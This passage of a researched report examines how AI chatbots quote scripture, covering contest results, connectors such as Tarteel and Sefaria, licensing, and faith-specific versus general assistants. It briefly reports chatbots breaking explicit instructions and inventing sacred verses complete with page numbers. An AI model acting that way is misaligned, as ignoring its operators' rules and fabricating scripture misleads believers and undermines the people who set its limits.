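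Each question also comes with six possible answers, one of which is correct. The HalluScoring 2026 contest uses them to test whether a system that spots an error can then identify the correct answer. Khaled Ziani's entry, described in *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering*, is a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B with extra training on Islamic questions. On 600 questions, it correctly judged whether Fanar's answer contained an error 93.5% of the time and picked the correct answer from the six 89.5% of the time.

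Ziani's system sometimes rejected an answer and then chose it anyway. Fanar named Anas ibn Malik as the last of the Prophet's Companions to die. The system correctly flagged this as wrong, but then picked Anas from the list of options instead of Abu al-Tufayl, the verified answer. Ziani suggests that the system favours options that resemble the answer it has just read. The prostration question poses the same risk, because one of its six options repeats Fanar's "18 and 29".

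A few of the apparent errors are debatable. When asked which verse makes fasting obligatory, Fanar cited 2:185, which tells those present in Ramadan to fast. The official answer is 2:183, which says that fasting is prescribed. Ziani's system lost a point for accepting Fanar's answer. That is harsh, since both verses support the obligation.

Ziani's 89.5% and the 68.18% for repair in IslamicEval come from very different tasks. Ziani's system chose from options that always included the right answer, and guessing would have scored about 17%. The IslamicEval systems had to search whole books for the right text or recognise that there was none. Ziani's scores may also be too high. His training data included 600 questions from the original HalluTruthQA collection, and he tested the system on 600 Islamic questions from its successor without saying whether the two sets overlap. Without any extra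 training, Qwen3-32B scored 86.8% for spotting errors and 86.3% on a similar measure of choosing answers.

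## Scripture tools inside general assistants

A developer can run a checker such as quran-validator on every answer before anyone reads it. Ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude don't control that step, but they can connect the assistant to a source of scripture. By 2026 many such connectors were available, and several of their makers promised an end to invented verses.

### What a user could connect

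YouVersion had put its Bible app inside ChatGPT by 21 February 2026, the date Roast's *Bible* (2026) gives for adding the app to its tracker. Drio's *Bible* gives 21 April as the date the app first appeared in Drio's catalogue. YouVersion's own description, which both trackers reproduce, lists the KJV, the NIV, the ESV and more than 2,000 other versions, along with audio Bibles and reading plans.

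Tarteel, which makes an app for reciting and memorising the Quran, has a connector for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to Tarteel, ChatGPT users can install it from the app directory with one click, while Claude users add it as a custom connector. MCPBundles' directory page, *Connect Tarteel to any MCP client in minutes*, lists the connector's 16 functions as of 2 November 2026. They cover translations, commentaries, recitations, prayer times and phrases that recur in different verses.

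Individual programmers have built smaller Quran connectors. *quran-search-engine-mcp* is free, needs no account, and has eight functions for searching the Arabic text by word or root. WideQuran also advertises 7,604 hadiths "from major collections". Sahih al-Bukhari alone contains about that many, so the database can't include several collections in full. Failing to find a hadith there is therefore weak evidence that it was invented.

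Similar projects exist for the Bible. *Announcing StudyBible MCP* describes a free one that Jayatillake designed using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He expects people to increasingly use computers through assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, so he thinks a Bible tool should be available there instead of in another app.

### One request from question to answer

Neither tracker lists the functions of the YouVersion app, but Tarteel's are listed in enough detail to trace how it would handle a request. For example, a ChatGPT user with Tarteel installed might ask for "the verse about no compulsion in religion, in Saheeh International".

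1. ChatGPT's software sends the model the question, together with Tarteel's functions and instructions for using them.
2. The model works out which verse the user means. Tarteel's search accepts only Arabic script, so the model has to remember that the verse is 2:256 or search for the Arabic phrase, *la ikraha fi al-din*.
3. The model asks Tarteel for its English translations and finds the code for this one, "en-sahih-international". Tarteel warns models not to guess these codes, because they follow no fixed pattern. The code for the Clear Quran, for example, is "clearquran-with-tafsir".
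4. The model requests verse "2:256" with that code.
5. Tarteel's server returns the stored text, and ChatGPT displays it in a panel.
6. The model writes whatever else the answer needs.

Tarteel's software handles only the fifth step. The model does the rest, and it relies heavily on memory for the second step, especially for a question about a subject such as divorce, because Tarteel's search matches words and won't find a verse that discusses the subject in different words.

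### Where accuracy can still fail

| What goes wrong | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| The user hasn't connected Tarteel | A verse from the model's memory |
| The model doesn't call Tarteel | A verse from memory that the user may think came from Tarteel |
| The model requests 2:62 | An accurate copy of the wrong verse |
| The model retypes the verse | Possibly a changed or missing word |
| The model adds "To you your religion, to me mine" without looking it up | One verse from Tarteel and one from memory, which look equally reliable |

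Connecting a tool can take some effort. In its *Quick Guide* of January 2026, Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, warns that its connectors work only with paid accounts and gives ChatGPT users eight steps, which include turning on "Developer mode" and pasting in a web address. Users then have to enable the connector from a menu in the text box. Someone could easily forget to do this and get answers from the model's memory.

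Even with the tool enabled, the model usually decides whether to call it. Two studies of web search, *Look It Up* (2025) and *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), leave this decision to the models they test. The second adds an instruction to search only for current information or for "obscure facts you do not know". A model following that rule would probably recite the verse about compulsion without looking it up, since the verse is neither new nor obscure. ChatGPT and Claude may have different instructions in their consumer apps.

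General models can quote scripture without a connector. In *JaleesBench*, Kadous and Olsen (2026) gave seven models everyday dilemmas about matters such as anger and envy. When they added that the user was a practising Muslim, the models cited the Quran or hadith in 64% to 98% of their first answers, apparently without any scripture tool. The researchers recorded only whether a citation was present, so some may be wrong.

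How much a skipped call matters depends on how well the model knows the text. Let $c$ be the chance that the model calls the connector, $q$ the chance that a quotation obtained through it is right, and $m$ the chance that a quotation from memory is right. The overall chance of a correct quotation is

$$cq + (1-c)m$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model calls the connector 80% of the time and that 98% of the quotations it gets from the connector are right. If it otherwise recalls a famous verse correctly 95% of the time, it will quote that verse correctly 97% of the time overall. For an obscure verse that it recalls correctly 30% of the time, the overall figure is only 84%. A model that skipped the connector only for verses it recalls reliably would do better, but it would need to identify those verses accurately.

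The connector can't protect against a request for the wrong verse, either. Tarteel's translation function checks that the reference has up to three digits on each side of a colon. The server may also reject verses that don't exist, but 2:62 exists and would pass that check. The user might still notice the mistake, because 2:62 promises a reward to believers, Jews, Christians and Sabians and doesn't mention compulsion. The mistake would be much harder to spot if the model had typed the right words and put "2:62" after them.

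### Text the model types and text the app displays

One Tarteel function displays a translation in a panel, and another passes it to the model as plain text. Tarteel instructs the model to use the panel by default when a user asks to see a verse, and to use the plain-text function only if the user asks for plain text or another tool needs the result.

A model can change a verse as it retypes it. Saheeh International begins 2:256 with "There shall be no compulsion in [acceptance of] the religion". A model could easily drop the bracketed words, or write the more familiar "There is no compulsion in religion". In a panel, the software copies the stored text to the screen, so the model cannot change it.

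Fanar-Sadiq takes a similar precaution with legal rulings that depend on exact wording. Its model can retrieve the stored verse to prevent what Abbas and colleagues call "paraphrase drift".

YouVersion probably uses a panel too, because both trackers label its app "interactive" and the sample request is "Open the Bible to John 1". It is less clear whether the app also gives the Bible text to the model. If it doesn't, the user could read an accurate John 1 in the panel and a misquotation in the model's explanation underneath.

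Panels suit people who want to read a passage but are less useful to someone writing a sermon with six quotations. The preacher needs the verses inside the text, so the model will probably type them, and the preacher will copy the model's version. Placeholders that the software replaces with stored text would solve this, but a connector can't add them on its own, because the assistant's maker controls how the answer appears.

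Some connectors rely on instructions instead. *Grounding Rules for quran.ai MCP* requires the model to fetch Quran text, translations and commentary instead of producing them from memory. According to MCPBundles, Islam Archive, another connector in the same directory as Tarteel's, requires the model to show results as returned and add nothing from its general knowledge. These rules target retyped and extra verses, the last two errors in the table, and they probably help. But the Palermo library's chatbot and Magisterium AI both broke explicit instructions, so a model could break a connector's rules too.

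### Who can use which Bible

Nobody owns the Arabic wording of the Quran, so a hobbyist's connector can supply the same canonical text as a large company's. Modern Bible translations usually belong to a publisher, so developers need permission to include one in an app. YouVersion says that building Bible technology and negotiating licences can cost some ministries millions of dollars. Its platform for developers includes Bibles from 36 publishers, but fewer Bibles than the 2,000 or more that YouVersion advertises in ChatGPT, presumably because some publishers let YouVersion show their text but not pass it on.

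Small connectors therefore tend to use free or old editions. Doxa supplies only the Berean Standard Bible, which its publishers released into the public domain in 2023. A larger collection, Holy Bible MCP 2.0, advertises 1,081 translations and 11,907,047 verses. That averages about 11,000 verses per translation, roughly a third of a complete Bible, so many must be New Testaments or other portions. Its listing on Glama, another directory, presents the 1912 German Luther Bible and the 1909 Spanish Reina-Valera as standard national translations. Protestant churches in Germany now use a 2017 revision of Luther. If a user requests that revision, the model has to report it as unavailable, quote the 1912 text labelled as such, or rely on memory.

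Publishers also have formal control over training. API.Bible, which supplies Bible text to apps and websites, bars developers from using that text to train or improve a language model without written consent from both API.Bible and the translation's owner. The ban covers even small excerpts and translations with Creative Commons licences, according to API.Bible's *What If I Want to Train AI With a Copyright Bible?* Developers also need consent to train on the King James Version through the service, although they could get the same text elsewhere. An app that displays scripture without training on it may be acceptable. Users can already connect Claude's desktop app to the service through Pipedream's *API.Bible MCP Server*.

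Biblica, which owns the NIV, is more permissive. Under the policy that Biblica (2026) brought into force on 1 June, companies with a licence may train and fine-tune models on its texts, within the terms of that licence. Their chatbots may also quote limited portions, but must do so verbatim. The policy has two further conditions that are awkward for a chatbot:

- Training must not leave a model able to reproduce the text, or anything substantially similar, outside the licensed product.
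- A company may not publish AI output derived from the texts fully automatically, without meaningful human review, unless Biblica agrees in writing.

The simplest way to satisfy the rules on quotation is to keep the NIV in a database and copy from it. A model can then quote the NIV exactly inside the licensed app, even if it can't recite the translation elsewhere. The requirement for human review is harder for a chatbot to meet when it replies in seconds, so it would probably need Biblica's written approval.

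Under these rules, a model could easily quote the KJV accurately but misquote the NIV. The KJV is free to copy, but a developer may remove copies of a modern translation from the training data or train the model not to reproduce them. The model still learns what the verses mean and much of their vocabulary, so when someone asks for the NIV, it may produce wording that is close but not exact.

Licensing is only part of the explanation, though. Biblica's policy binds only companies that have a licence, and a ban on training doesn't remove the many NIV verses already on websites. In Kaiser's test, far more models got John 3:16 right than Obadiah 16, although he asked for the NIV both times. Licensing can't explain that gap, which most likely comes from how often people quote each verse.

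### Jewish and Catholic texts

Sefaria's connector gives ChatGPT and Claude access to its library, which includes the Hebrew Bible, the Talmud and centuries of commentary. Sefaria suggests asking what Rashi, an eleventh-century French commentator, wrote about Genesis 1:6. It promises that with the connector "you can be sure you're getting a precise answer".

The Sefaria connector can return the right comment, but the model then has to explain it, and many of the library's Hebrew and Aramaic texts have no English translation. The model will translate those itself, and the reader may not realise that the English wording is new. A user who can't read the original would need to ask whether the translation came from Sefaria or the model.

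For Catholic teaching, the programmer JacobStephens2 has built a connector to Magisterium AI. *Magisterium MCP Server* describes its single function, "magisterium_query", as a source of authoritative church teaching with citations. The connector doesn't appear to be an official Longbeard product. The Islamic assistant Ansari also has a connector with one function, "answer_islamic_question", which its developers describe in *Ansari*.

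Both functions call another AI system. Sefaria's connector returns stored text, but Ansari's runs its own model, which searches the sources and writes an answer. ChatGPT or Claude can then rewrite that answer. If each model copied 98% of quotations correctly and their errors were independent, about 96% would still be correct after both stages. The second model could also drop the references or turn a cautious statement into a firm one. A connector that returned numbered catechism paragraphs, each with the date of its text, would make a case like paragraph 2267 easier to check.

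### Promises without measurements

The developer of *quran-search-engine-mcp* advertises "hallucination-free" access to the Quran, with "no LLM in the loop". The server itself uses no LLM and only looks up text. But an LLM writes the request and the final answer, so neither claim guarantees that what the user reads is accurate. A post about the server on Peerlist, a site where programmers show their work, promises to eliminate hallucinations "entirely", citing a successful search for verses about the prophet Yunus (Jonah).

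The maker of *Quran Cloud*, another small connector, shows one answer from Claude before connecting it and one after. This is the right comparison, but a single question can't establish an error rate.

No published test seems to have compared how accurately a current frontier assistant quotes scripture with and without a connector or web search, so the promises of "no hallucinations" are untested. In experiments, small models did better when they could look verses up, which is encouraging. Maragha (2026) concludes that ChatGPT-5 can recall the Quran accurately "when grounded", but is still weak at Arabic grammar and shouldn't interpret the text. Installing a connector doesn't guarantee that grounding, because the model may not use the connector.

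In a small test that Ansari's developers published of their own assistant, human raters found no hallucinations in 34 answers to questions asked during Ramadan. If the true hallucination rate were 8%, there would still be about a 6% chance of getting 34 clean answers, so the result doesn't rule out a fairly high error rate. The developers write that it is not "a guarantee". The test also doesn't cover answers that ChatGPT or Claude gets from Ansari and rewrites.

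Researchers could test scripture tools directly and fairly cheaply by asking one assistant for the same randomly chosen verses with no tools, with web search, and with a scripture connector, then scoring the wording and the reference separately. About 280 verses in each condition would give them an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 1%. They would also need to record whether the model called the tool, as *Look It Up* does for web searches, so they could tell whether a wrong quotation came from the model's memory or from a mistake in using the connector.

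## Faith-specific systems and general assistants compared

Nobody seems to have published a test in which a general assistant and a faith-specific one receive the same requests for scripture and can both look texts up. Most comparisons measure religious knowledge or theology, so they are only indirect evidence of how accurately assistants quote scripture.

### Ansari, Fanar and the general models

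Mushtaq and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison by having GPT-4o, Ansari and Fanar each write 50 essays on Islamic topics. The o3 checker scored every essay from 1 to 5. Separately, a software agent compared the three essays on each topic and picked the best.

| System | Citations | Islamic accuracy | Essays picked as best for Islamic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.38 | 3.93 | 8 |
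| Ansari | 3.32 | 3.68 | 42 |
| Fanar | 1.82 | 2.76 | 0 |

Ansari and GPT-4o effectively tied on citations, since a gap of 0.06 over 50 essays could easily be chance. The accuracy scores are hard to reconcile with the side-by-side comparison. If the more accurate essay always won, Ansari must have lost eight comparisons by an average of more than 1.5 points each and won the other 42 by very little. More likely, at least one of the two methods is unreliable.

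Ansari ran on GPT-4o or Claude at the time, so the test partly compares a general model with a related model that has retrieval and Islamic instructions added. Those additions made no visible difference to the citation score. Fanar also had retrieval but scored far lower, which Mushtaq and colleagues attribute to its small size and its context limit of 4,096 tokens.

Ansari's makers have since reported that it led the public IslamicMMLU leaderboard in May 2026 with 94.2%, just ahead of Gemini 3 Flash with 93.8%. But the general models tested in *IslamicMMLU* had no system prompt (standing instructions) and could write at most ten tokens, so they answered from memory, without tools. Ansari can run up to ten searches per question, and it now uses a Gemini model.

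On IslamicLegalBench, Ansari's hallucination rate was 21.4%, about the same as GPT-5's 21.3% and slightly worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 19.2%. Ansari was much better at challenging false premises in questions, doing so 96.1% of the time against 82.4% for GPT-5. This could matter for citations when a user asks for the hadith behind a false rule and the right answer is that none exists. For example, *Ansari* describes ChatGPT telling users in mid-2025 that washing the knees was a preferred step in the washing before prayer, which no verse, hadith or legal school teaches.

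Ansari also volunteers scripture far more often. Kadous and Olsen found that it cited the Quran or hadith in 97% of first answers to religiously neutral dilemmas, compared with 0–4% for general models that didn't know the user was Muslim. (Kadous is one of Ansari's makers.) Someone who wants scripture will prefer frequent citation, but it gives Ansari many more chances to misquote.

### The Bible Society study

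Kurlberg, Schwáb and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Bible Apps and Theological Bias*, asked secular and Christian chatbots six questions in a pilot study with the Bible Society, a British charity. Three questions were about biblical theology, and three asked the chatbots to explain particular passages, such as Exodus 3–4. The researchers disguised their location so that the chatbots would treat them as users in other countries.

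Christian Today's *Concerns raised over theological bias in AI Bible chatbots* names five systems: ChatGPT, Bible GPT, Cross Talk, Biblia Chat and Bible Chat. Other accounts mention four apps, probably because they leave out ChatGPT, the only secular one.

Church Times' *Bible Society backs testing of chatbots on scripture* (2026) lists some of the marking criteria: application to life, the author's intent, literary content, and using one part of scripture to interpret another. None of these involves checking quotations against a printed Bible, so a chatbot could apparently misquote Exodus and still score well. But the answers probably contain quotations, so the researchers could still check the wording.

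The study's main finding was that answers leaned towards conservative evangelical theology. Many presented one interpretation as definitive and rarely mentioned others, although the tone was often compassionate. Rees Green reports in *Chatbots have ‘evangelical’ bias, says Bible Society* that ChatGPT's piety surprised the researchers. Some of its answers began "Ah, the Bible!" A Christian label therefore did not reliably indicate how religious a chatbot would sound. Six questions are too few to rank the systems, and the press accounts do not report what effect the change of location had.

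The Cambridge Centre for Chinese Theology's *AI, Bible Apps and Hermeneutics* aimed to find out which traditions the apps favour on questions that divide Christians. It is useful evidence about that, but it can't show whether Christian apps quote the Bible more accurately than ChatGPT.

### The Gospel Coalition benchmark

The *AI Christian Benchmark* from The Gospel Coalition, an American network of evangelical churches, also tests theology. Seven Christian scholars graded seven platforms' answers to seven common questions, including "Who is Jesus?" and "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" Religion Unplugged's *Human Influence Can Shape AI Responses to Theological Questions* covered the results in September 2025.

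A score of 65 or more meant that an answer broadly agreed with the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement of Christian belief. A score of 80 or more meant that it also reflected the Coalition's founding documents and historic Protestant confessions. GPT-4o lost points for giving Muslim, Jewish and secular views of Jesus alongside the Christian one, and perfect quotations would not have prevented this. An answer that firmly affirmed the resurrection could misquote Paul and still score well.

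One question, "Is the Bible reliable?", is about whether people should trust the Bible, not whether the chatbot quotes it correctly.

The winner shows how much a model's skill in theology can differ from its accuracy in quoting scripture. It was a version of DeepSeek R1 built on Qwen3-8B, and a Qwen3-8B model got fewer than 7% of its Quran verses right in IslamicEval. English Bibles are easier to recall, and DeepSeek's extra training changed the model. Even so, the model that scored best on theology can't be assumed to quote most accurately.

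All seven platforms were general assistants, so the benchmark doesn't compare them with faith-specific systems, even on theology. The Gospel Coalition notes that every platform could score 100 if the user asked for an answer consistent with the Nicene Creed and a named tradition. Although adding that sentence to a prompt can change a model's theological emphasis, it can't supply the wording of a verse the model has never learned properly.

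### The case for a faith-specific system

With no decisive test, the choice depends on arguments about how people build and run each kind of system.

With a faith-specific system, the religious community can choose the edition. A Catholic developer can load an approved Bible and the current Catechism, so users don't have to name them in every question. But whoever chooses the texts also takes sides in disputes between believers. Ansari's instructions define it as a Sunni assistant. Shia Muslims have their own hadith collections, such as *al-Kafi*, and if Ansari doesn't search them, it may treat a report as untraceable even though Shia scholars accept it.

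Ansari's instructions require it to present the main positions fairly and not to promote minority opinions as mainstream. Somebody still has to decide which opinions are mainstream, and on legal questions its answers leaned towards the Shafi'i school, one of the four Sunni schools of law. Its makers disclose this leaning and publish the instructions, which largely answers the objection. An app that calls itself simply "biblical" gives users much less warning of its leanings.

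**The community can exclude unreliable material.** Ansari's hadith search returns the collection, number and grade with each report, a clear improvement on a web search, which could return the saying about seeking knowledge in China with no grade. But, as with Magisterium AI, unreliable material can still come from the model's training, and many of these apps use a general model built by someone else. Ansari has used GPT, Claude and Gemini models in turn, and its first version, in 2023, had no retrieval.

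The Lausanne Movement, a global evangelical network, says customised Christian chatbots are cheap to build and need little or no coding. Developers market them as "more Christian" than ChatGPT, a claim that is hard to verify. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* finds that Islamic chatbots differ widely in technology and transparency. Excluding invented quotations works best when software controls the quoted text, as in the exact verse lookup that Abbas and colleagues built into Fanar-Sadiq.

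**The community can set rules for abstention.** Ansari's rules require it to use only hadiths it has retrieved and to admit uncertainty. Yet it abstained on just 0.4% of the IslamicLegalBench questions, compared with 3.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and answered 11.2% incorrectly. This may be partly because Ansari's software limits the number of searches and then makes the model write the best answer it can. The limit controls costs, but it pushes the model to answer when its searches may have failed. A stricter rule would let the model answer in general terms but block any quotation it had not retrieved.

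Believers can hold the developers of a faith-specific system to account by complaining to them, since those developers share their standards and depend on their trust. Magisterium AI's makers, for example, evidently replaced a badly chosen quotation. But many religious chatbots are not overseen by any religious body. 960 The Patriot's *Study Warns ‘AI Jesus’ Chatbots Often Give Unbiblical Answers* reports that a professor studied five chatbots that speak as Jesus and found no church involvement in any of them.

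Small teams also tend to test less. Raihan Khan was a 20-year-old student when he launched QuranGPT, which crashed overnight under heavy traffic. Scientific American reports that he normally can't see users' questions and glimpsed some only during a software update. This protects users' privacy, but it also means he will rarely discover a wrong answer unless somebody reports it.

Finding people who know the texts well enough to mark 1,000 test answers would be a much bigger obstacle to better testing than computing costs. Ansari's makers put the cost of a typical conversation at about $0.10, so 1,000 test questions would cost roughly $100.

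### The case for a general assistant with tools

**General assistants have stronger models.** The leading general models were far better than the small Arabic ones at matching verses to their numbers, and a stronger model should also be better at choosing what to look up. This is a good argument against training a small religious model from scratch, but a weak one against an app like Ansari, which can use the same general models. The app's makers have to retest it whenever they change the model.

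If OpenAI corrects ChatGPT's advice about washing the knees, every user benefits, whereas dozens of small apps would each need their own correction. But an error also reaches every user, and the people best able to notice it can't fix it themselves. According to The Tribune, the Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee (SGPC), which manages major Sikh places of worship in India, had to write to more than a dozen AI platforms about altered scripture. Correcting a stored verse is much simpler than correcting what a model has learned. The maker of a connector can edit one database entry, and every assistant that calls the connector will then receive the right text.

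**A general assistant can draw on several traditions.** A hospital chaplain might need a psalm in a Jewish translation and a Quran verse on the same day. One assistant could fetch both through different connectors, while a Christian app might generate the Quran verse without looking it up or decline to quote it. A general assistant would also help someone compare what the Bible and the Quran teach about Abraham.

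This case relies on the model using the tools, but a model can skip the tool call and quote from memory. It may also fetch an edition that the user's community doesn't accept. Even when it gets everything right, no religious authority vouches for the complete answer. Tarteel can vouch for the verse it stores, but not for ChatGPT's explanation of it.

Some users won't need that endorsement, just as many people use a concordance without asking who approved it. The endorsement matters more to someone who plans to follow a ruling or teach a class.

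A user can also make a general assistant more faith-specific. *FaithfulBench* tested five leading models with no information about the user's faith, with one line naming it, and with a longer guide based on the tradition's sources. The single line produced faithful first answers, but the models often gave way when the user pushed for a different one. The longer guide improved both the first answers and the models' consistency under pressure. The test used moral dilemmas rather than requests for quotations, but the results suggest that a religious community could provide a guide and a connector for a general assistant without building its own chatbot.

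### A verse from Sirach

Suppose a Catholic and a Protestant each ask for Sirach 6:14. Sirach, or Ecclesiasticus, is a Jewish wisdom book from the second century BC. Catholic Bibles include it in the Old Testament. Protestants don't count it as scripture, although some of their Bibles, including the original King James Version, print it in a separate section, the Apocrypha. The King James Version translates the verse as "A faithful friend is a strong defence", while the Revised Standard Version has "sturdy shelter" instead of "strong defence".

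Both users should get the verse, since both asked for it. The Catholic would probably want a Catholic edition. The Protestant should also learn that the book is outside the Protestant canon, particularly if the verse is for a sermon.

| System | Likely result for the Catholic | Likely result for the Protestant |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic system | The verse in a Catholic edition | The verse, perhaps presented simply as scripture |
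| Protestant system with a 66-book Bible | No text, or a quotation from memory | No text, perhaps with a correct explanation |
| General assistant connected only to the NIV | No text from the connector | No text from the connector |
| General assistant with a choice of editions | The right text, if it picks a suitable edition | The right text, if it adds a note about the canon |

It would be wrong to say that a verse from Sirach doesn't exist just because some editions of the Bible leave the book out. A quotation checker with a 66-book database could make this mistake and mark an exact quotation as fabricated. Software should therefore distinguish verses that don't exist from verses in books that a particular edition leaves out.

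An empty search result could also lead the model to improvise. It might offer a verse about friendship from Proverbs, or confuse Ecclesiasticus with Ecclesiastes, whose sixth chapter has only 12 verses. A request for Sirach in the NIV is especially risky because the NIV doesn't include the book. A model could easily write a plausible modern translation and label it "NIV", which would be a fabrication even if the meaning were accurate.

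A Catholic system is the safest choice for a Catholic. For a Protestant, a general assistant with several editions of the Bible is better than a Protestant app that can't supply the requested text. The general assistant would also suit a Catholic and a Protestant choosing a reading for their wedding.

Without guessing anyone's religion, the general assistant could give everyone the verse, name the edition, and add that Catholic and Orthodox Bibles include Sirach while Protestant ones omit it or place it in the Apocrypha. If the assistant also retrieves the text, the faith-specific system loses most of its advantage on this request.

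### Offering no chatbot

A community can also decide that neither design is good enough. Asia Times reports that the Sikh makers of KhalsaGPT, a chatbot about Sikhism, have stopped active work on it after becoming concerned about inaccurate or inappropriate answers on sensitive religious matters. Their spokesperson said they respected the SGPC and had never intended to disobey a Sikh directive.

Sikh authorities have both complained about generative AI and restricted it. *Sikhism and artificial intelligence* cites a December 2025 news report headed "No AI films on Sikh Gurus", which attributes the warning to the Akal Takht, the highest seat of Sikh religious authority. Sikhs revere their scripture, the Guru Granth Sahib, as their living Guru, so an invented line is close to a false depiction of a Guru. The SGPC's president has called wrong versions of the sacred verses "sacrilege".

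In February 2026, NewsDrum reported the first meeting of an SGPC expert committee on AI, held after complaints about a Sikh-branded GPT app that had invented scripture. A panel member said in NewsDrum's *Silicon Valley’s next disruption is your scripture* that the invented lines came with page numbers. Standard printed copies of the Guru Granth Sahib share the same 1,430-page layout, so a false page number looks convincing but is easy to check.

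The same writer distinguishes search from generation. He argues that digital archives let Sikhs find scripture without creating new lines. YouVersion made a similar distinction when it kept AI search but held back its chatbot.

Withdrawing a chatbot prevents it from giving invented scripture the apparent backing of a religious name, which is a good reason to withdraw it if its makers can't check the answers. But users can still turn to ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, all of which were on the SGPC's list of platforms. In November, the Punjabi newspaper Jagbani (2026) reported that the head of the Akal Takht, Giani Kuldeep Singh Gargaj, had called AI-fabricated lines of scripture a serious challenge.

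The panel member wants AI companies to consult religious authorities and use verified texts. The Guru Granth Sahib would suit a connector well because it has one standard text and fixed page numbers. A connector could prevent many false quotations, but it wouldn't fully address the concerns of KhalsaGPT's makers, who also worried about what a chatbot might say in its own words.
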